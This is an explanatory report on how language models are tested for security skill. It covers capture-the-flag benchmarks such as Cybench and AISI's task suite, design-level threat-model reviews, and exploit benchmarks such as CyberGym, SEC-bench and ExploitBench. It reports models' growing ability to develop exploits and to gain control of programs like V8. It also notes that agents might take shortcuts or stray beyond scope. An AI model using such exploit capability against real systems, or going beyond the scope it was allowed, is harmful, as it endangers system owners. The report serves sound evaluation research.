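# Evaluating the security competence of language models: exploitation tasks and design-level reasoning

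## Two ways to test a model's security skill

Researchers have used language models, which can read and write code, to search programs for flaws, attack test systems, sort security alerts and write repairs. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on these uses, all published between January 2023 and March 2026. Model developers and outside firms also test new models for security skill, partly to judge how much a model would help criminals and partly to judge how much it would help defenders.

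In most published tests, the model must break into a deliberately weak system and find a secret string, the flag, which it submits as proof. The format comes from human contests called capture the flag (CTF). In a smaller group of tests, called design-level tasks, the model reads a system's design or configuration files and has to say where the risk lies. A good score on these tasks is evidence of a rather different skill from the one needed to capture a flag.

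### A small website and the words for what can go wrong with it

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), a set of security-review tasks on cloud systems, uses a simple image website as its sample case. A visitor's request first reaches a content network, a group of servers that keep copies of pages close to visitors. It then passes to a load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, and on to a web server, which runs the application. The images sit in a separate store, and the web server gives out temporary links to them.

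Engineers can define such a site in files that specify its servers, networks and permissions, and the cloud provider's software builds the system from those files. This is called infrastructure as code (IaC), and it lets a human or machine reviewer read the whole system as text before it is built.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. Definitions collected in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary include weaknesses in procedures, internal controls and design as well as implementation. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, likewise says that vulnerabilities can originate anywhere from the design phase to deployment. An exploit is the input or code that uses a weakness to cause an effect the owner did not permit.

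A misconfiguration is a wrong or poor setting. If the image site's code is perfect but someone has left the image store open to the public, the site has a misconfiguration. Definitions differ on whether it also has a vulnerability. According to NIST's *misconfiguration* entry, the institute generally counts configuration problems as vulnerabilities, but one of its validation programmes uses "vulnerability" only for software flaws. The distinction matters because a test built only from software flaws leaves out a good part of what goes wrong in a cloud system.

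Access rights, called identity and access management (IAM) in cloud systems, are the rules on which user or service may do what. The web server needs to read and write pictures. If its rights also let it delete the store, or read every other store the company owns, they are too broad, and any flaw in the server can do more harm. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026), a proposed method for analysing such risks, distinguishes authorisation, which is whether an action is allowed, from authority, which is what an actor could bring about. A server acting within its permissions can still do great damage, and checking each action in isolation would not reveal that risk.

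A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the example of the boundary between the public internet and a private network, and advises that calls across a boundary often need to be checked for who is calling and what they may do. The image site has one boundary where visitors' requests enter and another between the server and the store.

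A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong in a system, where, and what to do about it. Analysts often start from STRIDE, a list of six threat types that originated at Microsoft. Each type violates a property the system should have.

| STRIDE type | Property at stake | On the image site |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone passes as another user |
| Tampering | Integrity | A stored picture changes without permission |
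| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A user deletes pictures and no record can prove it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Strangers can view private pictures |
| Denial of service | Availability | The site stops responding |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary account gains an administrator's rights |

STRIDE is a checklist of six threat categories. Beyer points out that it produces an unmanageable number of threats on any sizeable diagram and has no way to rank them. Microsoft recommends it for novices but warns that it can miss design flaws that only someone thinking like an attacker would catch. These weaknesses matter for testing because a model can recite the six categories for any system.

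A bare language model takes one prompt and returns one answer, whereas an agent works in a loop. It looks at the current state, picks an action such as running a command, and uses the result to choose the next one. The harness is the software that makes this possible by giving the model tools, instructions and memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together.

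### Hiding a flag in the image site

To turn the image site into a capture-the-flag task, testers would build a working copy in an isolated environment, plant a flaw in it, and put a flag where visitors aren't allowed to read. The agent receives a one-line objective, the site's address and a command line. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* divides such tests into a sandboxed target, the inputs that set the difficulty, the tools and a grader. In the hard version, the agent gets no information about the flaw. An easier version gives it a description, as an attacker would have for a flaw that is already public.

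The agent submits a string, and the grader scores it 1 if it matches the real flag and 0 if it doesn't. Cybench, a well-known set of contest tasks, works this way. Related tests check for some other defined effect, such as a crash or a new file in a given place, and this report calls those "flag-scored" too. If the testers have ruled out every other way to get the flag, a correct string proves that the agent found and exploited the flaw, so nobody needs to read the agent's reasoning or judge its method.

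The drawback is that an agent that finds the flaw but fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that never finds it. Some designers therefore award partial credit for stages along the way, as Yan describes. Some also audit the record of each run to check that the agent used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

A single run is also noisy, so testers run each task several times, and there are two natural ways to add up the results. Anthropic writes pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and pass^k for the chance that all of them do. Take an agent that captures the image site's flag in 75% of attempts. Over three independent attempts,

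$$\text{pass@}3 = 1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%, \qquad \text{pass}^3 = 0.75^3 \approx 42\%.$$

Both figures describe the same agent on the same task. The 98% matters to an attacker who can retry freely, while the 42% matters to someone who wants the agent to check every release of the site reliably.

### Reviewing the image site on paper

In a design-level task, the model has to list a system's threats and suggest remedies, working from a diagram, IaC files or both rather than breaking into anything. Munshi and colleagues, who call capture-the-flag tasks valuable but too "gamified, bounded" to reflect real cloud systems, supply each of their systems in this form. The reference answer for each is a threat model written by two security engineers. Its entries include open storage, absent logging, missing encryption and trust boundaries that are too flat, meaning that parts which deserve different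 degrees of trust are grouped together.

For the image site, a reference answer might list that the server's access rights cover every store in the account, that no log records who deleted what, and that temporary links stay valid for too long. It might also include a subtler flaw in how the components fit together. For example, the content network might filter out hostile requests while the load balancer accepts traffic from anywhere on the internet, so anyone could avoid the filter by connecting directly to the load balancer. A model that examined the parts one at a time would probably miss this, because each component works as documented and the application code contains no errors.

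A flag shows that there is at least one way in, but not whether there are others. An agent that got in through a flaw in the server's code may never have looked at the access rights on the store. A reviewer, by contrast, has to cover the whole system, so one brilliant discovery does not make up for missing five other problems.

Marking such an answer is much harder. By Microsoft's standard, a well-written threat identifies who acts, what has to be true beforehand, what they do, and what follows for the system and its users. Two competent engineers will word the same threat differently, and one may split it into two. Munshi and colleagues handle this variation partly by measuring how closely the model's text resembles the expert's. One of their measures finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and another compares numerical representations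 of meaning. Resemblance is a rough proxy for correctness, because sentences with opposite meanings can share nearly every word, as do "The image store is open to the public" and "the image store is not open to the public".

The alternative is to have human experts or a language model grade the answers. Experts do this best, but they are slow and expensive. A language model used this way, called an LLM judge, can grade free text at scale, but Anthropic cautions that its verdicts vary from run to run and that testers have to calibrate it against human graders.

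### Counting hits, and asking what they mean

Once a marker has matched the model's findings to the expert's, two fractions describe the result. Suppose the reference answer for the image site lists 8 problems, and the model reports 10, of which 6 match. Recall is the share of real problems that the model reported, and precision is the share of its reports that are real:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{6}{8} = 75\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{6}{10} = 60\%.$$

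Either figure alone is easy to inflate. A model that lists 80 conceivable threats, including all 8 in the reference answer, has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, and an engineer has to read the whole list. A model that reports only the open image store has perfect precision and a recall of about 13%. The 4 unmatched reports may not all be wrong, since the experts could have missed something. Precision is therefore only as reliable as the reference answer, and a model loses marks for finding real threats that the experts missed. Flag-scored tests avoid this problem because they ignore precision. An agent can try twenty bad ideas before the good one and still score 1.

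Neither fraction shows whether the test measures the right thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls this construct validity and defines it as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. In an invented example, model A captures 9 flags out of 10, model B captures 3, and someone concludes that A understands system security better. To check, experts give both models ten unfamiliar designs, each with one serious flaw. If A finds 8 of the flaws and B finds 2, the conclusion has some support. If both find 5, the flag score was accurately measuring something else, perhaps persistence at a command line.

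Many benchmark articles don't report such checks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The two formats have different weaknesses. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of agent benchmarks, observes that when a fixed rule does the marking, as with a flag, the grader's reliability is not really in question, but the rule may not capture the intended ability. An LLM judge raises the same concern, and it is also unclear how often the judge agrees with a human. Flags therefore make marking more reliable, but people tend to credit that advantage to the whole test.

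### Three conclusions from one number

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), drawing on the theory of educational and psychological testing, treats validity as a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test. On that view, a security test can be called valid only with respect to a particular conclusion someone wants to draw from its scores. People usually want to draw one of three conclusions from security scores.

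One claim is that the model would be dangerous in an attacker's hands. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains the reasoning in unusual detail. The company reviewed past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It pairs each skill with a benchmark, explains what each benchmark leaves out, and calls excellent results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for its High rating. It still applied its High safeguards to the model because it could not rule out the capability. That precaution is sensible given the incomplete evidence, but it does not establish that the model has the capability.

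The missing evidence is mostly about attacks on defended targets. A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's higher danger level, if it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI restated these conditions before releasing its model Astra. A model can do well on isolated tasks without meeting either condition. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports average success rates of 100% on the firm's single-skill challenges in network attack and in vulnerability research, and 52% on those in evading defences. Irregular judged that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

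People also read the scores as a sign that the model would be useful to a defender, sometimes from the same figure that they read as a sign of danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* cites a rise in capture-the-flag scores from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 as an example of progress that brings benefits for defence and new risks of misuse. The scores are weaker evidence of the benefits than of the risks. Finding a way in is part of a defender's work, but the owner of the image site also needs to know which of forty warnings to read first, whether the proposed fix will break the temporary links, and whether the agent accessed only the systems it had permission to touch. Nie and colleagues note that final task success does not show whether an agent stayed within scope or used its evidence faithfully. Evidence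 of usefulness would have to cover the model's precision and the quality of its repairs, and ideally include a trial with working engineers.

People often use a third kind of test, the knowledge quiz, to support the broadest conclusion: that the model understands security in general. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits eight security benchmarks, many of them knowledge quizzes, on ten models to see how much the results depend on how a test is run and scored. One of the eight, SecBench, reportedly has 47,910 questions, but its makers released only 3,000, and the auditors could score only the 661 multiple-choice questions in English.

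To support a claim about general understanding, results must agree across quite different tasks and hold when superficial details change. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a composite ability separately and including variations of the same item, because language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. On the image site, the model would have to find the flaw in the server's code, notice on the diagram that traffic can bypass the filter, and notice this again after someone renames every component and redraws the diagram.

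## Capture-the-flag benchmarks

The first capture-the-flag tests for language models used tasks from student contests. InterCode-CTF, from 2023, has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform at high-school level. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) explains that each task has a written problem and a known correct answer, and that the agent works in a container, an isolated software environment that testers can discard after each attempt. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks and struggled with problems that took several steps of investigation. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) uses university-level tasks from CSAW, a contest that students at New York University organise.

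Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) designed *Cybench* to fix two weaknesses of these sets. Many tasks were easy. InterCode-CTF's creators, for example, needed only 3.5 minutes on average to solve one of theirs. Each set also came from a single contest and so had few recent tasks, which meant a model might have read the solutions in training. Claude 3 beat the median human score on CSAW's 2022 final but scored no points on the 2023 final, which came after the end of its training data. This raises the suspicion that the model had seen the 2022 solutions, though the 2023 final may simply have been harder.

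Cybench takes 40 tasks from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics and exploitation, plus a miscellaneous category.

### One task from start to finish

A Cybench task has a description of the goal, some starter files, and a program that checks the answer. One task is a small website whose login page asks for a one-time password. The agent receives the site's address, an instruction to capture the flag, and a copy of the source code with a dummy flag in it. The real flag exists only on a server running in a second container, so the agent scores only if its attack works against that server.

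In each round, the agent writes short notes on what just happened and what it plans to do, followed by one command. Its container runs the command, and the output goes into the agent's memory, which holds the opening instructions and the last three rounds. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds and one attempt per task. The checker accepts a flag that the agent submits or one that appears in a command's output.

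The benchmark also includes subtasks, a series of questions leading up to the flag, to give credit for partial progress. For the login page, the questions ask which file exposes the account details, which file contains the flaw in the password check, how the flaw works, and finally what the flag is. In one run, GPT-4o named the wrong file for the flaw, but the next question named the right one. GPT-4o answered everything else correctly and captured the flag, scoring 4 out of 5 on the subtasks and full marks on the task. Because subtasks can contain hints like this, a flag captured with their help is weaker evidence of competence than one captured without it.

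Earlier benchmarks measured difficulty by the points that contest organisers assigned before anyone had tried the tasks. Cybench uses first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Because they are the fastest times rather than typical ones, and the contests drew different teams, a 50-minute task from one contest may well be easier than a 30-minute task from another. First solve time is still a better measure than an organiser's guess because it is based on an actual solve.

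The rules on attempts vary considerably between tests. For *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026), Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, gave 10 models 10 web challenges and ran each pairing 10 times, for 1,000 runs in all. The agent had up to 100 turns and three tools: a planner, a command line and a flag checker. The agent learns immediately from the checker whether a string is the right flag, so a wrong guess uses one turn. In Cybench, submitting an answer ends the attempt, so scores from the two tests would not be comparable even on identical tasks.

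### From 17.5% to 100% in twenty months

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024. These four captured the most flags without guidance.

| Model | Flags, no guidance | Flags, with subtasks | Subtasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

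With 40 tasks, each flag is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the leader beat GPT-4o by only two tasks, with one attempt per task. The ranking also depends on which score is used. OpenAI's o1-preview answered more of the intermediate questions than any other model but captured only 4 flags, which suggests that it often understood parts of a task but could not finish it.

First solve time, the time the fastest team took to solve a task, predicted the models' success very well. Of the tasks with a first solve time of 11 minutes or less, 73% were solved by at least one model. Without guidance, no model solved a task with a longer first solve time. The harness also affected scores, but not in a consistent direction. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agents three attempts and a more flexible terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20.0% and GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10.0%.

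In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had solved each of the 35 Cybench tasks it tried on all ten attempts. The company left out the benchmark's other five tasks because of limits in its own infrastructure. It called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models and was considering whether to keep reporting capture-the-flag results. It also found that its automatic grading had marked some correct submissions as wrong.

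Other public benchmarks have also become too easy. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, whose agents beat every public benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, Slater had dismissed the tests as "useless". Armadin sells AI attack testing and so has a reason to promote its agents, but Anthropic's result is consistent with his account.

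A saturated test can no longer rank the best models, but it still shows a minimum level of ability. A model that solves all of Cybench can do without help what took the fastest human teams many hours, at least on those tasks. The contest organisers published detailed solutions, which a model's training data could have included by 2026, so some of the rise from 17.5% to 100% may come from memorisation.

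### The AI Security Institute's short tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked models' security skills since 2023 using its own tasks. By mid-2026, its short-task suite contained 96 tasks. AISI's July 2026 comparison, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 of them so that it could include older results. Each model had 5 attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them.

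| Level | Tasks | Human experience |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | Technical background, little security experience |
| Apprentice | 25 | Roughly 1–3 years in security |
| Practitioner | 19 | 3–10 years |
| Expert | 8 | 10 years or more |

AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models from four months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The comparison is weakest at the expert level, which has only 8 tasks, so a single task that happens to suit a model raises its score by 12.5 points.

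Scores have risen quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, and two years later the best of them averaged 50%. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at such tasks, with a larger token limit, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

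AISI also turns these results into a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given probability. At 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI would expect it to succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the best models' horizon is $h_0$ today and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

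$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

AISI has revised its estimate of $d$ more than once. In late 2025 it estimated an upper bound of roughly eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This change raises the growth over a year from about 2.8-fold ($2^{12/8}$) to about 5.9-fold ($2^{12/4.7}$). Two more models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above even the faster curve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, leaves open whether they were an exception or the start of a new trend.

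AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) finds that, for models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The measured doubling time therefore depends partly on the token limit testers choose.

Rapid growth is the safest conclusion here. When AISI left out any single model from before Mythos Preview, its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a separate group that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

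The exact figure is less reliable, as is any horizon for the newest models. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. To estimate a model's 80% point, AISI needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and it had almost none left. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

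### Unpublished and harder sets

Testers can delay saturation, though perhaps not for long, by writing harder tasks and keeping them private. AISI reported in March 2026 that success on the hard tier of Irregular's private set had risen from near zero to roughly 60%.

The best models are much further from a perfect score on a newer private benchmark. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks models on 100 unpublished labs, each a deliberately flawed website or programming interface. The agent gets no source code or hints. Each lab has four stages, from the first break-in to the end of a chain of steps, and counts as solved only if the agent proves it completed all four. In the results of 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 labs solved, ahead of Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each.

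Much of the difference between Cybench's 100% and BB Arena's best score of 22 comes from the rules. Cybench often supplies the source code, and BB Arena never does. BB Arena's all-or-nothing count also leaves out partial progress, and Claude Opus 5 often got in but could not complete the chain. It proved 178 of the 400 rungs, with 88 in the 22 labs it solved and 90 in labs it did not finish, an average of a little over one per unfinished lab.

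BB Arena also left 11 of the 31 configurations it tested (each a model at a given effort setting) unranked, because safety refusals had stopped them in more than 10 labs. The 20 ranked configurations do not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored well in Irregular's tests. So 22 is the best score among models that mostly didn't refuse, and it's a poor guide to the most any model could do.

Some of the differences in the ranking seem to reflect effort more than skill. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol solved 5 labs and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12, but the newer model spent about 6 minutes on each lab and the older one about 10. Costs vary more than scores: BB Arena paid $923 for Claude Opus 5's run and $33 for that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved one lab fewer. That price difference is probably more important than the one lab for judging how much a model would help criminals.

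### Human teams on the same tasks

First solve times compare a model with a record that humans set earlier, but Hack The Box has had AI-assisted and human-only teams compete at the same time. Its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 set 36 challenges over 72 hours. Its March 2026 report, *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, compares the 120 teams that used AI agents with the 958 human-only teams. People supervised the agents throughout, so the results don't show how well models perform alone.

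The headline figure is that AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate. The same document gives overall solve rates of 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of only 1.7. Both figures are correct. Hack The Box calculated the larger one by dividing the AI rate by the human rate for each challenge and then averaging the ratios. A challenge that 3% of AI teams and 0.5% of human teams solved would contribute a ratio of 6, although very few teams in either group solved it. The 1.7 ratio is the better summary of how much more the assisted teams solved.

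Among the top 5% of teams, the averaged ratio fell from 3.2 to 1.69. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. There were three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. AI-assisted teams at this level were about four times as fast, and Hack The Box concludes that AI makes elite teams much faster but not much more capable. Published accounts conflict on speed across the wider field. Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved at least one challenge, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average.

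In NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box calls a controlled comparison, human and AI-assisted teams had the same challenges and the same time limit, but teams chose which side to enter. Of the human teams that attempted a challenge, 54% never solved one, compared with about 27% of the AI-assisted teams. It is unknown how much of that gap the agents caused, because a group that had already built an agent by November 2025 was probably more committed than the average human entry.

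The company's 2026 contest has the same difficulty. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had agents. But agents submitted only 4.2% of all flags, and Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that the association does not prove that agents caused the stronger results. Strong teams may have adopted agents sooner. All of these results predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the human lead at the top may no longer exist.

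### The case for and against flags

If the agent didn't cheat, a captured flag proves that it reached a working result without help and recovered from whatever went wrong along the way, which a knowledge quiz can't show. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* recounts a finding from CAIBench, a collection of more than 10,000 security test items, that a model's security knowledge does not translate into ability to attack or defend. Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen contest tasks are effective proxies for real hacking, though they grant that each task usually shows a single skill. AISI makes the same reservation even about its expert-level tasks, because real attacks join dozens of steps across many machines.

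The format also removes much of what makes security work hard. First, the testers must know that a flaw exists, because a zero would mean nothing if the task might be impossible. Cybench therefore includes a working solution to every task, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* dropped some InterCode-CTF tasks as unsolvable. But this means an agent can safely keep trying until something works. The owner of the image website from the previous section doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and needs a reviewer who can also stop and report that the site is sound.

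Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task, but according to Anthropic, it found no new exploit when outside testers put it in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The model may have missed an exploit, or there may have been none to find. Flag-scored tests avoid such targets because this kind of result is hard to score, but defenders routinely face the same uncertainty.

Each task also has only one goal. The run ends once the agent has the flag, so the agent never has to rank flaws, repair anything or keep the site working for visitors. Flag scoring doesn't measure precision, so false alarms only waste a few turns.

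Testers could fix some of this while still using flags. To penalize false alarms, they could remove the flaw from half the copies of the image site and deduct marks each time the agent claimed to have broken into one of those copies. Ranking is harder to add because someone has to decide which flaw is worse, so the marking again depends on human judgement.

Defenders of the format reply that a verified end state is much harder to fake than a plausible report. A fluent list of threats may fool an LLM judge, but fluent writing won't help an agent produce a random string stored on a server. BB Arena goes further and counts a rung only if the lab's own software detected the action and the agent's record contains a proof unique to that copy of the lab. Hack The Box asks its agents for a written account of each attack but doesn't score it.

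The defenders are right that flags are hard to fake. For judging whether a model could break into a weak system without help, a flag is better evidence than any essay. But the objections above are about what the test requires, so reliable marking doesn't answer them.

Flags are also attractive for training because they are reliable. Training agents on 486 runs that ended in a correct flag from CTF-Dojo, a set of 658 automatically built challenges, raised their scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* objects that nobody examined how those runs had reached the flag before they were used for training.

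## Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

Unlike the flaws that contest organisers plant to be found, flaws in working software are accidents, often buried in several hundred thousand lines of code with no deliberate clues to their location. Researchers who want to test models on such flaws usually start from vulnerabilities that have already been fixed. When developers fix a vulnerability in an open-source program, the public record contains the code before and after the fix, and often a note on what was wrong. A tester can give an agent the old version and use the new one to check its answer.

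### Turning an old repair into a task

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects, all taken from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs random inputs until something breaks. In the main version of the task, the agent receives the code from before the fix, a working copy of the program, and a description of the flaw with a median length of 24 words. It has to write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The median codebase has 387,491 lines, and the median fix changes seven lines.

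The old and repaired versions of the program both contain sanitizers, built-in checks that halt the program when it misuses memory. An answer counts if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one. A crash in both would suggest that the agent had triggered a different flaw.

The first scores were low. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws, the best result among eleven models, most of which ran without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 7.7% to 22.0% on a sample of 300 flaws. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% without it. These were all 2025 models, so the scores are a baseline and a poor guide to how current models perform.

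Wang and colleagues also had two of the models search the current versions of 431 projects for any vulnerabilities. GPT-5 found 22 zero-days (vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before) and GPT-4.1 found 7. Since GPT-5 also does better on the benchmark, they conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Two models ranking in the same order on both tests is weak evidence for that, though the zero-days are impressive in themselves.

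*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws on the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A team of language-model agents rebuilt each program, reproduced the flaw and isolated the fix. This produced 200 usable flaws from 898 candidates, at a cost of $0.87 each. The 200 are not a representative sample. The agents succeeded with 21 of 34 candidates from mruby, a small language interpreter, but only 2 of 48 from the much larger PHP, so the benchmark probably leans towards flaws that models can easily reproduce.

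SEC-bench tests agents on writing a proof of concept that triggers a flaw and on repairing the flaw. A proof of concept succeeds if the sanitizer reports the right type of flaw in the right place. For a repair, the agent gets a working proof of concept, and the patched program must compile and no longer trigger the sanitizer's report on that input. The best initial scores, both with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were 18.0% on proofs of concept and 34.0% on repairs.

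The repair rule is loose, because a patch that blocks the one known input and breaks a feature elsewhere would pass. Wang and colleagues write that patching needs further development as a test, partly because of the problem of checking that a program still works. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark that covers discovery, proof of concept and repair for 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects.

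CVE-Bench applies the same idea to web applications in 40 tasks. Web flaws rarely cause crashes, so success means achieving a specific harm, such as reading a protected file or copying a database. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that the best result in the original study was 13%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had stopped using CVE-Bench by September 2026 because its models had saturated it, as they had the company's internal capture-the-flag set.

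### When a correct answer fails the check

CyberGym's before-and-after rule discards many correct solutions. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six model set-ups on 344 flaws in three very large programs: the Linux kernel, V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and SpiderMonkey (Firefox's equivalent). Together, the set-ups produced 464 correct solutions. The rule would have discarded 204 of them, typically because the repaired version still crashed on a closely related bug or ended with a harmless error.

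Counting any crash in the old version, by contrast, credits models for crashes that don't involve the intended flaw. The open model Kimi K2.5 crashed V8 on seven tasks but triggered the intended flaw on only two. The choice of rule also changes the ranking, because the strict rule removes 31 of GPT-5.5's 49 V8 solutions and penalises the strongest model most.

Lee and colleagues instead run each answer on the old version, the repaired version and the latest version, and have an LLM judge decide whether the crash came from the intended flaw. Checked against manual review, the judge had a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2%. That is much better than one would expect from a judge marking essays, probably because this judge reads sanitizer reports, which often give the exact file and line, so fluent writing is less likely to mislead it.

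GPT-5.5 solved 58.4% of the tasks, the best result in the study. It solved 77.4% of those on Linux and about 46% of those on the two browser engines. Claude Opus 4.6 hit the 90-minute limit on 67 of the 103 V8 tasks but solved 61.1% of the ones it finished. Those were presumably the easier tasks, so this doesn't show that it is the stronger model.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports the latest score, 85.4%. OpenAI used an earlier version of the benchmark with 183 flaws, all in the browser engines, and changed the grader because it found that the public one often misidentified the code that had caused the crash. The closest comparison is therefore a rough one, with GPT-5.5's score of 46%.

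### From a crash to full control

A crash proves that a flaw is real, but an attacker usually wants to run their own code on the machine, which is much harder. A test that stops at the crash doesn't show whether a model could do this. Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to find out how far a model gets between causing a crash and running its own code.

The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8. The agent receives the old source code, a short description and the fix, but no working exploit. The grader checks 16 outcomes in five levels. For the higher levels, the grader generates new random values in each round and requires the agent's program to succeed in three rounds, so an agent gets no credit for merely claiming success. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached a given level in at least one of three attempts.

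| Level | Outcomes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 2 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 23 | 27 | 37 |
| Gain limited control inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 16 | 13 | 35 |
| Gain access to memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Take control of the program | 2 | 0 | 1 | 18 |

The sandbox here confines damage to V8's own memory. Reaching the faulty code mostly takes reading, because the fix shows where it is.

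If triggering a flaw were enough to pass, roughly as in CyberGym, GPT-5.5 would look somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, with 27 flaws against 37. If passing required reaching the top level, the count would be 1 against 18, but this higher pass mark would hide other differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 would tie at zero, although Gemini gained limited control on 16 flaws and Haiku on none. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a real case in which benchmarks obscured a difference between models. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, which made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

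Lee and Brumley also wanted to separate the effect of the model from that of its harness, so they ran the benchmark in three arms. In the main arm, every model gets the same plain tools and 300 turns. A coaching arm adds automatic reminders, for instance to submit unfinished work or to keep going. The last arm, which they ran only for GPT-5.5, uses the developer's own command-line tool, Codex.

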